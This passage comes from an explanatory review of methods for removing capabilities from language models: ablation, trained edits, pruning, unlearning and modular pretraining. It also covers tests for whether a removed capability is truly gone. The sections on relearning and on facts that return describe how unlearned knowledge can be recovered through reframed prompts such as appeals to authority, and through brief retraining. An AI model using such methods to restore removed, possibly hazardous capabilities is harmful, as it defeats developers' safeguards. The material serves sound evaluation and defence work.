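Self-repair makes a component's ablation score smaller than its direct effect. The head in the example writes 0.5, but the model loses only 0.2 when the head is removed. Both numbers are correct, but using the 0.2 to measure what the head does in the intact model would understate its role.

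Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable when researchers only need to sort components into important and unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom changes which ones stand out. Borderline components may still end up in the wrong group. To limit the distortion, they suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

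Ablation tests can miss an attention head's role when another head acts as its backup. If two heads can each supply an answer alone, removing either one leaves the answer intact, so both score zero when tested separately. Masking a whole group of heads at once helps only if the group includes the backup.

The kind of self-repair matters to someone who wants to remove a capability. If the ablation did little because of a backup, the model can still produce the answer by another route, but if a counterweight explains the small loss, that loss isn't evidence of a second source of the capability.

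### How much a trained edit removes

Instead of looking for the right component, one can train an edit to lower performance on a chosen task. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, add a small trainable matrix to each weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward blocks. Each addition has rank two, which means that it is a sum of two products of a column and a row. Weight orthogonalisation makes a change of rank one, but a formula determines it, not training. The main part of the training loss is

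log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

The aim is to make a right answer such as "bonjour" no more likely than a wrong one such as "adios". Another term keeps the edit's effect on general text small.

Fu and colleagues made a separate edit for each of 24 capabilities of a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. Average accuracy on the targeted tasks fell from 67.5% to 41.6%. The table shows six of the 24 capabilities. Perplexity on general text was 11.1 before the edits.

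| Capability | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4 | 19.4 | 11.2 |
| Language translation | 82.5 | 57.5 | 11.1 |
| World knowledge | 76.3 | 65.8 | 12.4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5 | 75.0 | 11.0 |
| Language generation | 100.0 | 77.8 | 50.6 |

The edit meant to remove world knowledge left most of it in place. The test sets were small, and the two percentages match a drop from 29 to 25 right answers out of 38. Facts about different subjects may have little in common beyond general language ability, which the edit was supposed to preserve.

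Even the large drops are doubtful evidence that a capability was deleted. Fu and colleagues count an answer as right if the model finds it more probable than the wrong one, so a model that had lost all arithmetic should score about 50%. A score of 0% suggests that the edited model consistently prefers the wrong answer, which it could hardly do without information about which answer is right. However, exact ties would also count as failures, and the table may use a different measure, since some tasks start well below 50% in the intact model. For moral reasoning, the researchers print two examples, and in both the intact model favoured the right word by less than 0.03 in probability. A slight shift between "yes" and "no" could remove that lead without affecting any moral knowledge.

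Fu and colleagues infer from the success of such small edits that capabilities occupy only a few dimensions. The edits may instead have disrupted a small part of the model that turns intermediate results into an answer. Retraining the edited models would help decide between these explanations, but the study includes no such test.

### Relearning

Pruning is more drastic than shifting a preference between two answers, because it sets the weights of the selected neurons to zero. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to find names in text. They ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and pruned the top half. This cut the F1 score for finding names from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915.

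After retraining, the concept of a place name reappeared in earlier layers than before pruning. The neurons that acquired it had often responded to related concepts already, and they kept part of their old function. But retraining used the labelled examples for the task, and the original training had taken only three passes. The experiment shows that a pruned model can quickly learn the task again, but not that the knowledge survived the pruning. In DistilGPT2, a similar model, pruning random neurons did more harm than pruning the selected ones, so the ranking may also have missed neurons that the task depended on.

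Later studies used retraining texts that don't contain the answers. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites three in which language models recovered forgotten answers after training on such texts. If a model that never learned the answers doesn't produce them after the same training, the information must have survived in the edited model's weights. Such recovery is much stronger evidence of suppression than relearning from the original data.

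The causes are less clear. *When Forgotten Facts Return* describes one proposed cause, which is that the harmless sentences resemble the forgotten ones in syntax. It also describes a matching defence, paraphrasing the texts during unlearning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that unlearning makes the answers less likely but leaves the structure that produced them. Training on a related topic can then strengthen that structure more than its alternatives. This account applies to knowledge learned in later training stages, not in the initial training on general text.

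Retraining a model on the forgotten texts themselves can still be informative if a model that never saw them is trained on them too, for comparison. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with three common methods quickly recovered the answers. A new method slowed the recovery, but a model trained without the texts from the start learned the answers even more slowly.

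### Facts that return when the question changes

Some unlearned facts come back without any retraining. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, used two methods to make four models unlearn facts about the Harry Potter books and about US senators. WHP trains a model to continue the relevant prompts with generic text. GA+KL directly lowers the probability of the facts and penalises changes to other outputs. The researchers then asked each question about the facts plainly and in three other framings, such as a request to a Hogwarts records official to confirm a character's house.

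This appeal to authority produced a higher share of correct answers than the plain question in 14 of the 16 combinations of topic, method and model. For Harry Potter facts in LLaMA-3.1-8B after GA+KL, the share rose from 16% to 33%. Testing with plain questions alone can therefore greatly underestimate what a model still knows.

Not all of this is leakage in the strict sense. The intact models were also correct more often on questions that mentioned more entities, or better-connected ones, so some framings may make a question easier. In LLaMA-2-13B there was also little forgetting to undo, since WHP lowered its recall of facts about senators only from 55.5% to 50.6%, averaged over all framings.

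Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to name more closely connected people or places. This raised recall from 11% to 69% after WHP but lowered it from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. They conclude that WHP leaves the route to a fact intact, while GA+KL damages it, especially for well-connected facts. The framing results fit this conclusion poorly. The appeal to authority had the highest connection scores but still raised recall in all eight combinations that used GA+KL, so something else about that framing must have helped.

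### Testing whether a capability is gone

A test for suppression should try to bring the capability back by means that would not create it in a model that lacked it. If an edit was meant to remove translation into German, the test can start with rephrased prompts that ask for whole sentences instead of single words, offer several answers to choose from, or have a character in a story speak German. The unedited model should get the same prompts, because some versions are easier for any model.

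Researchers can use a probe to look for the skill inside the model even when the model's answers don't show it. The probe should be non-linear, such as a small neural network, because the guarantee for linear erasure covers only linear predictors. It could predict from the model's internal states whether a proposed German word is the right translation. A flexible probe could learn some German from its own training examples, so it should be tested on words that don't appear in them. Researchers should also train the same probe on a model that never learned German. The results would point to surviving knowledge only if the probe did better on the edited model than on this one.

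Brief retraining on harmless data is the most demanding of these tests. The texts should contain nothing that teaches the removed skill. For German translation, they could be English recipes. If German translation returns, and the same recipes do not produce it in a model that never learned German, the edit had only suppressed it. Often no such comparison model is available. For a skill learned during the initial training, getting one means training a new model without the relevant texts, which is practical only for small models.

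If the capability returns in any of these tests, it was still there. Failing to recover it doesn't prove that it is gone, because a different question or longer retraining might succeed.

### Training a capability into a removable part

Developers can avoid much of this problem if they decide before training which capabilities they may want to remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present GRAM, a method that adds a small module for each chosen domain to every feed-forward block. Each block sums the outputs of its main part and whichever modules are on. The modules resemble the reserved heads and neurons that Wybitul and colleagues used to vary overlap.

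Training on a domain's texts always updates that domain's module but updates the shared parts of the network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Training on general texts sometimes switches on a random module, so that the model works with or without that module. To remove a capability, one leaves out the module for its domain.

The researchers measured performance by the compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that it needs to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means equal performance. They began with children's stories and treated four story topics as removable domains:

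| | GRAM | Separate models trained without the removed topics |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| A topic that was kept (alien encounters) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A topic that was removed (deadlines) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The ratio for the removed topic stays well above zero because stories about deadlines use much the same language as other stories. Even a model that has never seen a story about deadlines can predict most of the words in one.

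In a model with 800 million parameters, the removed domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to models trained without them. To test whether the capabilities were only suppressed, the researchers retrained the models on 512 text sequences from each removed domain. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as models never trained on the domain. An unlearning method applied after ordinary training had also worked well at first, but retraining mostly reversed its effect.

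GRAM did better than data filtering when half of the training texts had no domain labels. The ratio for removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which has to treat unlabelled texts as general. Roland and colleagues suggest that a module already specialised in a domain absorbs most of the information about that domain in the unlabelled texts, but they haven't tested this directly.

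Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal was more complete and more resistant to retraining in larger models. Part of the added resistance may come from the test, because the retraining sample stayed the same size while the original training data grew. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

GRAM takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each of the five combinations of domains tested. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model adds 49 million parameters, and all four together add 197 million. Adding small trained adapters to a finished general model worked about as well for one domain at a time, but performance fell when several adapters were on together.

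The larger drawback is that developers have to choose the domains and label at least part of the data before training, so the method can't help with a model that already exists. Heavily overlapping capabilities may still be impossible to separate. Roland and colleagues measured loss instead of performance on practical tasks, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. The complete model also keeps every capability, because switching a module back on restores what it contains, so a capability is missing only from copies without its module.
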